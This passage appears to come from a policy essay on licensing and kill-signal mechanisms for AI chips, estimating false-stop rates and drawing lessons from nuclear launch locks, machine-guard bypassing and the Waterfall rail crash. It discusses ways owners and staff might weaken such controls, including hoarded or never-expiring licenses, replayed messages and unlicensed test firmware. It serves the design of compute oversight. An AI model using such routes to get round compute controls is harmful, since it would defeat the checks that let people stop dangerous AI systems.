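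The system may have made Soviet leaders more cautious. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired article in which Yarynich and another Soviet veteran, Zheleznyakov, say that its purpose was to restrain their own side. A leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Expiring licenses would give an authorizer similar but weaker reassurance. If it only suspected that unauthorized users had a group of chips, it could investigate for a few days, because the chips would soon need new licenses anyway.

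### Where a dead-man chip fits

Perimeter's nickname, Dead Hand, makes it sound like the closest relative of a dead-man switch. The resemblance is only partial.

| | While contact lasts | After contact is lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapon with a coded lock | Can't fire until the code arrives | Still can't fire |
| Perimeter, once activated | Waits | Can order a launch if it also detects explosions |
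| Dead-man chip | Runs | Stops when its license runs out |
| Kill-signal chip | Runs | Keeps running |

Like Perimeter, a dead-man chip responds when messages stop, but its response is to stop working until somebody authorizes it, which has the same result as a coded lock. A mistaken response by Perimeter could have started a nuclear war, while a chip that stops by mistake interrupts work that its owner can resume after loading a new license. That interruption could still be serious in a hospital, but horror at the Soviet system isn't a good reason to reject expiring licenses.

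Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions are nearly the same as Perimeter's, but an officer would have made the decision without Perimeter's machinery.

### Eight zeros

American officers worried that a lock might keep them from firing when ordered, and Blair believed this fear had led them to make one lock useless. He said the code for unlocking Minuteman missiles was 00000000 from 1962 to 1977, and that every crew knew it. Robert McNamara, who had insisted on the locks as Secretary of Defense, was "absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him, according to Blair's account in *how likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*.

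After the House Armed Services Committee asked about the story, the Air Force replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM", meaning a Minuteman missile (Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014)).

Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own manuals. One from 1973 shows a panel with eight small wheels for entering the code and states that under normal conditions they "will be set at 00000000". The launch checklist included a step for a crew member to turn the switch that unlocked the missiles, but no step for entering a different code first. The 1978 manual added a step for the crew to insert an unlock code.

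He also quotes the official history for 1977 of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. It describes a plan to end each launch center's "independent launch capability by removing the launch enable code" from the center and sending it with the launch order instead. This is the most damaging evidence against the Air Force's position, because it shows that the crews already had the code. The manuals make it very likely that the digits were zeros, but even a random number would have given no protection against the crews who held it.

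Bellovin (2004), in *Re: "The secret code is 00000000"*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, adds the correction that the Minuteman lock was a use control system, which governs the missile carrying the weapon, rather than a PAL, which sits inside the weapon. A thief who removed the warhead would have left the lock behind. Bellovin wasn't surprised by the all-zero code, since the Pentagon had worried a great deal that a faulty lock or procedure would prevent a launch.

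Resentment may have contributed. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, writes that senior generals disliked Kennedy and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them, although it was about weapons in allied countries. Bellovin credits the change to real codes to Blair, who complained to Congress. Blair himself attributes it to Strategic Air Command's effort to save money by having fewer crews, which led it to let one of the two officers on duty sleep. That weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other, and a working lock replaced that safeguard.

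The two-person rule was weaker than it looked. Two officers had to turn separate keys, several meters apart, within a few seconds of each other to launch. Bellovin has read that launch officers worked out how one person could turn both keys, by fastening a spoon to one and pulling it with a string.

A license that never expires would be a licensed chip's equivalent of eight zeros. An authorizer worried about outages could issue one to every important customer, and the chips would still pass every test of their cryptography. An auditor would have to examine the licenses issued as well as the circuit that checks them.

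### Submarines

The US Navy went without coded locks for much longer. Bellovin says only that a use control system had been added to submarine missiles "by 1997", some 35 years after Kennedy's memorandum. Before it was added, crews relied on procedures that needed several keys and the cooperation of many people aboard.

The Navy had practical reasons. Foreign troops don't guard the missiles on an American submarine, and a thief can hardly reach them. Sending a code to a submarine is also slow. Bellovin gives a rate of one bit a minute for the extremely low frequency radio that reaches a submerged submarine. A 12-digit code contains about 40 bits, so it would take about 40 minutes to arrive, even without the rest of the order. A submarine can receive faster signals nearer the surface, but an enemy can find it more easily there.

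Britain's missile submarines can fire without a code from London. Each new prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" to the commander of each submarine, saying what to do if an attack has destroyed the British government. The letter stays sealed in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only after concluding that nobody is left to give orders. One of the checks is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The letter may order the commander to retaliate or not to. The prime minister makes this decision in advance, without knowing the circumstances, so that the commander can carry it out even if communications are cut.

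Like a submarine, an air-gapped data center is hard to reach with messages and may have work that can't wait. Operators of classified data centers could reasonably ask for the same exemption from coded locks, or for the equivalent of a sealed letter, such as a year of licenses in a safe. The exemption made sense for submarines because each navy chose, trained and supervised its crews. An authorizer would need similar confidence in a data center's operator, and couldn't have it in a buyer it knew only through a reseller.

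Blair concluded that American practice had leaned "much more strongly toward always", at least for the most destructive weapons. The locks were strictest on weapons in allied countries, where the government trusted the custodians least. If chip licensing followed the same pattern, foreign buyers would get short licenses, and domestic laboratories would get long ones or need none. That would suit an export control but do little about a dangerous AI system that an American company was running at home.

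### An idle weapon and an idle chip

AI chips differ from nuclear weapons in that their owners need them running every day. Nuclear weapons, as Sandia notes, can lie dormant for decades, so their owner loses almost nothing by keeping them locked until there is a war. An AI chip makes money only while it runs. If chips rent for $2 an hour, a center with 10,000 of them loses $480,000 for each day they are idle.

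The lock on a nuclear weapon may never have to open, so engineers can make it fail safe for 30 years by making it very hard to open. They can't do the same for a licensed chip, because it needs a new license every few days and each renewal is a chance for something to go wrong.

The owner of a licensed chip would also have more reason to weaken its lock than a missile crew did, because every time the lock stopped the chip by mistake, the owner would lose the use of it. A missile crew had no use for its missiles in peacetime, and if Blair is right, it set the code to zeros only because its superiors feared being unable to obey an order.

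## How often each design would stop chips by mistake

Nobody has counted false stops in either design, but process-plant engineers have formulas for estimating such stops. AI companies have also published how often their clusters already break down.

### Where false stops come from

In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand sort the causes of mistaken shutdowns in industrial systems. A part may break in a way that sets off a shutdown, the system may lose power, or a person may make a mistake. The system may also respond to a false demand, as when a fire detector mistakes reflected sunlight for a fire or correctly detects a flame from a welder. An automatic monitor that could send kill signals might make both kinds of error. It could mistake ordinary network traffic for an attack, or detect a real break-in that a company had ordered to test its own security.

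The two chip designs are exposed to different causes.

| What goes wrong | Kill-signal chip | Dead-man chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone forges a stop command or sends a genuine one to the wrong chips | Stops | Has no receiver, so keeps running |
| The authorizer breaks down or wrongly refuses a renewal | Keeps running | Stops when its license runs out |
| The owner loads a license late | Needs no license | Stops until the license arrives |
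| A clock runs fast or a meter overcounts | Keeps running | Stops early |
| The circuit that controls the chip breaks | Usually keeps running | Usually stops or miscalculates |

Defenses against tampering add more false stops. Engineers sometimes design a system to trip when it finds a fault in itself, because the fault might prevent a real shutdown. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) includes such trips in the false-trip rate. Petrie's firmware similarly discards a license when two meters disagree. The glitch detectors in his later design might also react to a faulty power supply. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even if tamper-detecting enclosures rarely gave false alerts on any one chip, the alerts could interrupt training on a cluster of thousands. If an enclosure responded to a false alert by destroying its chip, the stop would be permanent.

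Memory can also fail. O'Gara and colleagues point out that flash memory wears out if a chip saves its counter too often, and that a badly timed power cut could leave the wrong number stored. Some of Petrie's alternative blocks record each license in one-time memory, which needs a high voltage to write. Several blocks would probably share one source of that voltage, so if that source failed, none of them could record another license.

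### Energize to trip, de-energize to trip

In process engineers' terms, a dead-man switch is a de-energize-to-trip system, which acts when power or a signal disappears. Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety* gives the example of a shutdown valve that electricity keeps in its normal position. If the power or the controller fails, or a cable breaks, a spring moves the valve to its safe position. A kill signal is an energize-to-trip system, which acts only when it receives a signal and needs power to do so.

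Whether a broken part causes a false trip or prevents a real one can depend on the design. In *Energise to trip?*, Foord and Howard cite data showing that about 90% of failures in relays (electrically operated switches) leave the circuit open, so no current flows. In a de-energize-to-trip system, those failures cause false trips, and only the other 10% or so prevent a real trip. In an energize-to-trip system, about 90% of relay failures prevent a real trip and about 10% cause false trips.

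Foord and Howard consider the choice less clear-cut than the traditional view, in which de-energize-to-trip favors safety and energize-to-trip favors availability. They conclude that energize-to-trip can work, though it is more complex and easier to get wrong. According to *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a device that can't fail safe needs backup power and backup communications that will survive the emergency. A kill-signal chip would likewise need more than one route for the command.

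### Voting

Engineers can reduce both false trips and failures to trip by giving a system several channels and tripping it only when enough of them signal a trip, a method called voting. In one-of-two voting, either channel can trip the system. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* describes two controllers wired in series, so that either can cut the power. This makes a failure to trip less likely but raises the rate of false trips. In two-of-three voting, the system trips only when at least two channels signal a trip.

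Suppose each channel develops hidden faults at a rate of λ per hour. These faults would keep the channel from acting, and engineers find them only by testing it every T hours. Each channel also sends false trip signals at a rate of s per hour and takes r hours to repair. If no single cause affects two channels at once, Ye's general formulas reduce to the following. The worked figures use λ = 10<sup>-6</sup> and s = 10<sup>-5</sup> per hour, a test once a year (8,760 hours) and a repair time of eight hours.

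| Arrangement | Chance of failing to act when needed | | False trips per hour | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One channel | λT/2 | 1 in 228 | s | One in 11 years |
| One of two | (λT)²/3 | 1 in 39,000 | 2s | One in 6 years |
| Two of three | (λT)² | 1 in 13,000 | 6s²r | One in 24,000 years |

A hidden fault is equally likely to appear at any time between two tests, so it lasts for half the interval on average, and the average chance that a single channel is faulty is λT/2. One-of-two voting fails only if both channels are faulty. The chance of that is (λt)² at time t after a test, which averages (λT)²/3 over the interval. Two-of-three voting fails if both channels in any of the three possible pairs are faulty, so its chance of failing is three times as high. A false trip under two-of-three voting requires one of the three channels to misfire (3s) and then one of the other two to misfire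 before the first is repaired (2sr), and multiplying these gives 6s²r.

One false trip every 24,000 years is too optimistic an estimate, because real channels share power supplies, designs and maintenance crews. Ye's full formulas therefore include β, the fraction of faults that affect every channel at once. If β is 5%, the two-of-three system trips falsely once in about 230 years, and its chance of failing to act rises from 1 in 13,000 to about 1 in 3,500. Nearly all the remaining false trips come from shared causes, so a fourth or fifth channel would hardly reduce them.

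A chemical plant might have one such system, but an AI cluster would have one in every chip. Suppose 16,384 chips each had a kill-signal receiver with the rates in the table. With single receivers, a chip would stop by mistake every six hours, and about 72 chips would keep running after the authorizer sent a real command. With one-of-two receivers, fewer than one chip on average would keep running after a real command, but a false stop would occur every three hours. With two-of-three receivers, a false stop would occur about every 17 months, and one or two chips would keep running after a real command. Here r is the time the operator needs to notice a bad receiver and replace the chip. A simple digital receiver should be more reliable than these rates suggest, but its designer would face the same trade-off.

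### Ten thousand blocks in every chip

Petrie's security blocks are an extreme case of one-of-two voting. Every block controls something essential, so one faulty block out of 10,000 can stop the chip. As Lundteigen and Rausand write in their slides, safer designs are more prone to spurious activations.

False stops multiply with the number of blocks. A cluster of 16,384 chips with 10,000 blocks each has about 164 million blocks. If each block halts falsely at a rate of 10<sup>-10</sup> per hour, or once in more than a million years, the average time between false stops somewhere in the cluster is

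1 ÷ (10,000 × 16,384 × 10<sup>-10</sup>) ≈ 61 hours.

At 10<sup>-12</sup> per hour it is about 254 days, and at 10<sup>-8</sup> only 37 minutes.

Petrie gives no failure rate for his blocks. He acknowledges that flaws in them could prevent legitimate use, and he expects chipmakers to control this risk as they do for a chip's other circuits. The failure rate of whole GPUs allows a rough estimate. *FFTrainer (2025)* puts the mean time between failures of most GPUs at 80,000 to 100,000 hours. The blocks would contain about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. If they caused the same share of its failures, each block would fail at a rate of 5 to 6 × 10<sup>-12</sup> per hour, and the cluster would have a false stop every 41 to 51 days.

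This estimate could be too high or too low. Many GPU failures come from memory and connections instead of logic circuits, so blocks may break less often than their share of transistors suggests. But the estimate covers only broken hardware and leaves out design errors, oversensitive glitch detectors and lost licenses.

A broken block might also let the chip keep running but produce wrong answers, which could be worse than stopping. Such errors are hard to trace. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 37 interruptions from numerical errors in one training job. They traced all of them to seven machines, but each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped to enormous values. A block that halts should therefore also raise an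 alarm that the operator can read, which Petrie's description doesn't include.

Voting could make the blocks more reliable too. Each block could contain three copies of its circuit and stop only when two agree. A broken copy would stay broken, because nobody can repair it inside a finished chip. Even so, at 10<sup>-10</sup> faults per copy per hour, the chance of any false stop in the cluster over five years would be about 1%. Without voting, there would be roughly 720 false stops. If 5% of faults hit all three copies of a circuit at once, about 36 false stops would remain. The copies would raise the blocks' share of the transistors from 0.5% to about 1.5%, and the circuit that counts the votes would give an attacker a single target in each block.

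Petrie suggests putting several allowance counters in each block so that an attacker can't unlock it by disabling just one. If any counter can halt the block, each extra counter makes false stops more likely.

### How often clusters break down anyway

Large training runs already stop often. Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on up to 16,384 H100s and counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) repeats this count. At 10<sup>-10</sup> mistaken stops per block-hour, security blocks would have added about 21 interruptions, an increase of 5%. At 10<sup>-12</sup>, they would probably have added none.

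Newer clusters show a similar picture. Lablup, a company that makes software for managing GPUs, recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter (2026)* gives an older example, Meta's OPT-175B run, which restarted about every 14 hours. Multiplying the time between interruptions by the number of GPUs makes the clusters comparable. (The figure for 32,000 GPUs assumes eight to a server.)

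| Cluster | Time between interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 992 A100s (OPT-175B) | 14 hours | 14,000 |
| 16,384 H100s (Llama 3) | 3.1 hours | 51,000 |
| 504 B200s (Lablup) | 78 hours | 39,000 |
| About 32,000 GPUs (Meta) | 2.6 hours | 83,000 |
| 100,000 GPUs (Meta) | 18 minutes | 30,000 |
| 16,384 chips, false stops by blocks at 10<sup>-10</sup> only | 61 hours | 1,000,000 |

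*SPARe (2026)* cites evidence that the time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. Scaling up from the job on 32,000 GPUs by that rule gives an interruption about every 50 minutes on 100,000, but Salpekar and colleagues report one every 18 minutes. Lablup quotes another estimate of about 30 minutes. Mistaken blocks at a rate of 10<sup>-10</sup> would stop such a cluster far less often, once every ten hours.

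An interruption delays training by more than the time it takes to replace a chip. During training, a cluster periodically saves a checkpoint, which contains a copy of the model and the other data needed to continue. After a failure, the operator finds a replacement chip, restarts the software, reconnects the chips to one another and loads the last checkpoint. The cluster then repeats the work it had done since that checkpoint. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) measured recovery on 64 GPUs using two of the faster existing methods. It took 88 seconds, including 53 seconds to repeat lost work.

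Larger clusters take longer to recover from a failure. Salpekar and colleagues found that reconnecting the chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with 20 seconds for a normal step. In total, recovery took up to ten minutes at the largest scale. With a failure every 18 minutes, that left 44% of the time for training. Their method raises this to 80% by letting most of the cluster keep training while one part restarts.

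Checkpoints themselves take time, so an operator has to balance frequent saving against lost work. *SPARe* reproduces a formula for the interval that keeps the cluster training for the largest share of the time:

interval = S + √(S² + 2S(F + R)),

where S is the time to save a checkpoint, F the time between failures and R the time to restart. With one minute to save, ten minutes to restart and Llama 3's failure rate, the best interval is about 21 minutes. Adding false stops from security blocks at 10<sup>-10</sup> shortens it to about 20. Each false stop would cost about 20 minutes on average, ten to restart and ten of repeated work. At one every 61 hours, that is roughly half a percent of the cluster's time.

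Licensing could also slow recovery from ordinary failures. In eight of Lablup's 17 cases, the error code was one that requires resetting the GPU or rebooting the server. If that cleared the chip's allowance, as a power cut does in Petrie's 2025 design, the chip would need new licenses before it could rejoin the run. This might add seconds if the authorizer issues them automatically, or hours if somebody has to carry them into an air-gapped building. An operator could avoid the delay by keeping spare chips powered and licensed.

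### Scattered faults and common failures

All these calculations assume that chips fail one at a time. Operators already prepare for such scattered faults with checkpoints and spares. Lablup's cluster, for example, kept three of its 63 servers in reserve. Faults also tend to recur in the same places. In Lablup's cluster, three servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job, though some of those exclusions were precautions. Removing a few bad chips might therefore prevent many false stops.

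A common-cause failure stops every chip at once, so spares don't help. With a kill signal, this would nearly always take a signed command, either sent by mistake or signed with a stolen key. With licenses, a long outage at the authorizer or a forgotten certificate renewal would be enough. In either design, a bug in shared firmware could also halt every chip on the same day.

If a common failure stopped the 16,384-chip cluster for one day, the cluster would lose as much time as it would from 72 scattered stops of 20 minutes each, or about six months of false stops by blocks at 10<sup>-10</sup>. The difference between a common failure and scattered stops is even greater for chips that answer users' requests instead of training a model. If one chip stops, the operator can send its requests to another, but if they all stop, the service is down.

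Restarting everything at once would strain the authorizer as well. After a power cut, 16,384 chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 164 million new licenses. Signing them at 23,000 a second would take about two hours, even if the authorizer had no other customers. Small tests might not reveal this. Lablup describes a storage bottleneck that appeared with 60 servers but not in tests with two to four. If software retried failed jobs automatically, as Lablup's does about every 11 minutes, the jobs would keep failing until the licenses arrived.

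### The missing measurements

A false-stop rate for security blocks is the easiest of the missing figures to obtain. A manufacturer would need about 30 billion block-hours without a false stop to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10<sup>-10</sup> per block-hour. A thousand chips with 10,000 blocks each would reach that total in about four months. Showing a rate below 10<sup>-12</sup> would take the same chips 34 years, but at 10<sup>-10</sup> the blocks would already be a minor cause of interruptions.

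The test should run on working clusters, with their heat, voltage dips and frequent restarts, and record wrong answers as well as halts. It would also measure how often glitch detectors and tamper sensors raise false alarms on AI chips, a rate nobody has published.

Failures that affect many chips at once are much harder to measure because they are rare and depend on an organization that doesn't exist yet. A four-month trial might not include a single long outage at the authorizer, and it would provide almost no evidence of how often officials send a kill signal to the wrong chips. The records of certificate authorities could provide a first estimate of both, since these organizations also sign messages around the clock and sometimes revoke the wrong certificate. An authorizer could improve that estimate by logging every outage, late renewal and mistaken order from its first day, including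 those caught before any chip stopped.

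## Why operators disable safeguards that trip too often

False stops also give operators a reason to disable a safeguard. The operator loses time or money immediately with each one, but can't see the accidents the safeguard prevents. An operator who has never had such an accident may decide that the safeguard does nothing useful. If a machine guard slows its user by 10 minutes a day, a bypass that takes 12 minutes to set up saves more time than it took by the second day, and about 40 hours over a working year.

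### Bypassed guards on German machines

Many machines have a switch that stops the moving parts when somebody opens the guard. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a German study, used two surveys to find out how often people defeat such devices and why. The average time for a bypass was twelve minutes.

The first was a short questionnaire that 940 people from the metalworking industry filled in. About 65% were accident insurers' inspectors or company safety specialists, according to the full report from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers. On average, respondents estimated that nearly 37% of protective devices were permanently or temporarily defeated. Company safety specialists put the share at just under a third. These figures are opinions, because the questionnaire asked people what percentage they believed to be defeated.

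For the second survey, inspectors completed a longer form whenever they found a bypassed device on a routine visit or staff told them about one. The resulting 202 cases help show how and why people bypass devices, but they can't show how common bypassing is, and they probably include too many bypasses that are easy to see. In about three-quarters of the cases, workers didn't need to make or buy a special tool or key. They bridged the switch, removed it, or unscrewed the key-like part that operates it and left that part plugged in.

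About a quarter of the machine operators said the bypass let them work faster and produce more. Others wanted to see the work, which the guard hid. Workers had no safe way to do the job with the safety device working on about 30 to 40% of the machines where they had bypassed it for automatic running or setup. When workers bypassed a device for one special task, they left it bypassed during normal running in more than two-thirds of cases.

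Inspectors also rated the danger higher than operators did, at 4.23 on average against 2.53 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high). DGUV explains that a worker who has taken a risk a thousand times without harm comes to believe that harm never happens. Yet 27 accidents and 13 near misses had occurred on the 202 machines, though the bypass didn't necessarily cause all of them. Companies tolerated the bypass in almost 60% of cases, and in about 14% they expected it of their operators.

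A later survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, covered every industry but relied on volunteers recruited through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media.

| | First survey, 2004 | Later survey, 2020–2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | 940 | 839 |
| Industries | Metalworking | All |
| What they estimated | Share of protective devices bypassed | Share of machines with a bypassed device |
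| Average estimate | Nearly 37% | 27.2% (39.6% in wood and metal companies) |

The later survey included industries where bypassing is less common, so the fall from 37% to 27.2% doesn't show that bypassing has become rarer. Even the two figures for metalworking aren't exactly comparable, since a machine with five guards counts as bypassed if only one of them is. More than half of the later respondents believed that bypassing had declined over the previous decade.

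Managers' attitudes seem to matter a good deal. Where managers tolerated bypassing, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and 36.8% reported an accident caused by bypassing, compared with 17.9%. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports that bypassed devices are said to cause about 10,000 injuries a year.

### Removing the reason to bypass

EN 1088, the European standard in force during the first survey, already ruled out switches that people could defeat by hand or with a common object such as a screw, a key or a coin. But 58% of the machines in the 202 cases dated from 1995 or later, and about half carried the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European safety law.

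ISO 14119, the international standard that replaced EN 1088, requires designers to consider whether users would have a reason to defeat an interlock (a switch that stops the machine when a guard is opened), and to remove or minimize that reason. If some incentive remains, they must make the interlock harder to defeat, for example with a coded switch or a control system that detects when a switch never changes position. DGUV publishes a matrix for assessing the incentive. For each task done on the machine, the designer checks whether people can do it with the safeguard working and what they would gain by bypassing it.

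In the later survey, 63% of respondents named finding and clearing faults among the tasks for which people most often bypass safeguards. Just over half named setup, and about as many named repairs. Designers can add a slow mode that lets a technician safely watch the moving parts. Without such provisions, a safeguard can prevent the machine from doing its job. In *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices*, Tomei (2012) describes at least twice reviewing machinery that its protective devices had made unusable.

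Licensing would also be most annoying during repairs. Under Petrie's 2025 design, a technician who restarted a faulty server six times would need new licenses six times. RAND's scheme, which lets an unlicensed chip run at 1% of its performance, is closer to the approach in ISO 14119.

### The Waterfall accident

On January 31, 2003, a train from Sydney to Port Kembla left Waterfall station with 47 passengers and two crew. Less than two minutes later, it entered a curve at about 117 km/h, overturned and hit a rock cutting. The driver and six passengers died. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* found that the driver had very probably become incapacitated while the train was under full power, possibly because of a heart condition.

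The train was a Tangara, which had a dead-man pedal. Drivers had to hold the pedal in a middle position, or twist and hold a handle instead. Too much or too little pressure on the pedal would apply the emergency brake. The pedal took 84 to 96 newtons to set, but stayed set until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons. The driver weighed about 118 kg. Investigators put police volunteers of the same build in a simulator and found that the weight of a limp driver's legs could hold the pedal in position.

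The railway had known about this since an instructor reported it in November 1988, the year Tangaras entered service. The manufacturer couldn't reproduce the problem at first, then wrote in 1991 that it could theoretically happen with a driver heavier than 115 kg. The investigators found no evidence that anybody had made the pedal safer since. Drivers tested its basic operation every day, and it worked correctly when investigators tested it after the crash, but it had failed when the driver was incapacitated.

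Drivers had also found ways to defeat the pedal. Some told investigators, directly or indirectly, that colleagues wedged the stick of a signal flag between the desk and the pedal. All 29 cars in a random sample had wear marks consistent with such a stick, and eight had a gum-like substance that would have helped it grip. Maintenance staff may have made some of the marks. But drivers had complained that the dead-man controls caused injuries similar to repetitive strain, so they had a reason to look for relief even though the pedal wasn't stopping trains by mistake. Users can lose patience with a safeguard because of the effort it demands, as well as because of false stops.

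Nothing suggests that the driver at Waterfall had wedged his pedal. The accident is therefore evidence of a bad design that nobody corrected. The evidence of deliberate bypassing comes from the marks in the other cars.

### Demanding a fresh response

A pedal detects pressure, which can come from an alert driver, an unconscious one or a stick. A vigilance device instead requires the driver to act again at intervals. It typically waits, shows a light, then sounds an alarm and finally applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. Modern versions restart the wait whenever the driver moves a control. A study for the Special Commission concluded that such a device, already fitted to another Sydney fleet, would have prevented the Waterfall accident.

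The ministry's investigators didn't consider a vigilance device a complete substitute for the pedal, because a train can sometimes reach a dangerous speed before even a short vigilance cycle ends. After another accident, the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, suggested that vigilance devices might work less well on busy city lines. The Special Commission recommended that every train have at least two independent engineering defenses against driver incapacitation. ONRSR's *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (2018) reports that the state government supported this in principle and replied that nearly all of its operator's passenger trains already had them.

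A driver can defeat a pedal by wedging it down, much as someone can defeat a license check by replaying an old message. A vigilance device, like a nonce in a license, prevents this by accepting only a response to its latest prompt. If the prompts come at regular intervals, though, a driver can learn to respond without thinking. One Australian operator changed its locomotives to random intervals of up to 65 seconds to prevent this "muscle memory", according to ATSB's *Concern regarding a vigilance timing cycle*. The person who raised the concern objected that prompts could come every 25 seconds on long journeys, and that drivers had to look away from the track to check the light. The complaint reflects one person's experience and includes no measurements, but it shows how a stricter check can create a new burden and risk.

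Even a fresh response doesn't prove that anyone is paying attention. After two American freight trains collided, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the crew of one had fallen asleep. An automatic horn sequencer had kept that train's alertness device from acting. ISHN's *NTSB to railroad industry* explains that such a device restarts its timer after inputs that don't necessarily show that the crew is engaged.

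A signed nonce proves only that the holder of the signing key answered this particular request. If the authorizer's software approves requests automatically, the signature will be fresh and valid even if nobody has reviewed the customer for years.

### Pressure on license rules

A chip's owner has even less reason to tolerate false stops than a worker who bypasses a machine guard, because the guard protects the worker's own hands, while a switch in a chip mostly protects other people. But a lawful data center has a lot to lose if inspectors find that it has altered its chips, and it can complain to the authorizer instead. Tram drivers in London objected openly when their employer tried to introduce a device to monitor alertness after the 2016 Croydon crash, which killed seven people. Rail Engineer's *Microsleep causes accidents* reports that their union called strikes on two days.

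Chip owners would probably ask for longer licenses first, because an outage that stops lawful chips angers paying customers. Longer licenses also give smugglers more time, but this has no visible victim, so nobody lobbies for shorter ones. If the authorizer started with seven-day licenses and doubled their length after each such outage, four outages would extend them to 112 days.

Owners would also want automatic approval. Suppose an authorizer reviews 5,000 customers a week and its checks wrongly flag one honest customer in 1,000, or about five a week. If the checks also flag one smuggler every ten weeks, staff see about 50 false alarms for each smuggler. An employee who approved every flagged application would be right 98% of the time and would avoid 50 complaints. Investigating the fifty-first application as carefully as the first would take unusual discipline, especially if a large customer's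 chips were about to stop. The German machine operators' low estimates of danger show how a warning can seem unimportant to people who have worked without being harmed.

Some customers would ask for exemptions, and hospitals and power companies would have a good case. A few exemptions can undo much of what short licenses achieve. With seven-day licenses topped up daily, the average chip runs for 6.5 days after the authorizer stops renewing. If 1% of the chips have 910 days of life left and licenses that will outlast them, the average rises to 15.5 days. At 5% it is 52 days. Smugglers would also have a reason to pose as exempt customers. An exemption granted for one emergency may stay in force afterwards, as most of the temporary bypasses in the German study did.

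If the rules allow owners to store licenses, they can hoard them without permission. After one bad outage, any prudent operator would keep a few weeks' supply, and honest owners would resist a proof-of-use rule that took it away.

This is a prediction, but the weakened locks on American nuclear missiles suggest that operators can weaken safeguards even where the stakes are much higher. An authorizer could make this easier to notice by publishing the average license length, the share of exempt chips and the number of flagged applications its staff approve.

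### An authorizer who has been wrong before

Kill signals give owners little to complain about day to day, so the pressure falls on the person who has to give the order.

Suppose that person thinks there is a probability p that a group of chips is taking part in an attack. Let H be the harm from leaving guilty chips running and C the cost of stopping innocent ones. Stopping is worthwhile when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

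p > C ÷ (C + H).

If H is 100 times C, the official should give the order once the probability of an attack reaches about 1%. If the official has been blamed for one mistaken order and another now feels ten times as bad, the threshold rises to about 9%. If another feels a hundred times as bad, the threshold rises to 50%. Any attack continues while the official collects the extra evidence. Officials may face less blame for waiting, because they can say that the evidence was unclear.

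The Waterfall train also had something like a kill signal, a guard at the rear with an emergency brake. The railway counted on him to stop the train if the driver collapsed, but he didn't use the brake. The investigators found that nobody had trained guards to recognize a speeding train, that many drivers exceeded the limit on that stretch, and that the guard was probably very tired. Some junior guards were also reluctant to challenge drivers, and drivers expected a call on the intercom or bell before anyone pulled the brake. The guard said he realized something was wrong only when the train didn't brake at its usual place, and by then it was too late.

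His failure was mainly one of recognition, so it is only partial evidence that fear of blame delays orders. It does show that a stop command is of little use if the person holding it hasn't practiced deciding when to use it. Regular drills would help. A rule that protects officials who order a stop in good faith, and compensates owners when the order was wrong, would reduce the personal risk of ordering one.

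A lawful company that lost a day's work to a mistaken shutdown order might also start blocking commands, as smugglers would. This could be as easy as bridging the switch on a machine guard.

### Harder to bypass than a machine guard

Supporters of licensing can fairly object that a chip is much harder to tamper with than a switch on a metal door. Nobody can defeat thousands of security blocks in 12 minutes with a screwdriver. The German evidence comes mostly from devices that were easy to bypass and easy to restore before an inspection, so we can infer little from it about what the same workers would have done if each attempt had required a laboratory and risked ruining the machine.

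People bypass some types of safeguard less often than others. In the later survey, 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently bypass movable guards, but 15% said so of devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when somebody breaks a beam. DGUV attributes the difference to light barriers getting in the way less. Light barriers may also be harder to defeat, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

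The objection is convincing about the hardware, but better circuits can't stop an authorizer from issuing a year-long license or approving every request. As tampering becomes harder, an owner gains more by asking for such concessions.

The manufacturer's own staff sometimes help customers bypass safeguards. In 19 of the 202 German cases, the manufacturer's service or installation staff had shown the customer how to bypass the device, and in ten the machine had arrived with a means of bypassing it, such as a code or a key. Among the later respondents, 21% had seen a manufacturer's employees defeat a safeguard during installation or servicing. If a major customer's cluster stopped and the authorizer didn't answer, the customer would call the chipmaker's engineers, who might have test firmware that needs no license. The chipmaker's sales department would want them to help.

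## What failing safe costs, and how to set license length or combine the designs

When deciding whether to refuse customers' requests for longer licenses, an authorizer has to weigh the cost of stopping honest owners' chips by mistake against the harm others could do with their chips before their licenses run out. Rental prices give a rough idea of the cost, but the harm is much harder to estimate.

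### One million idle chips

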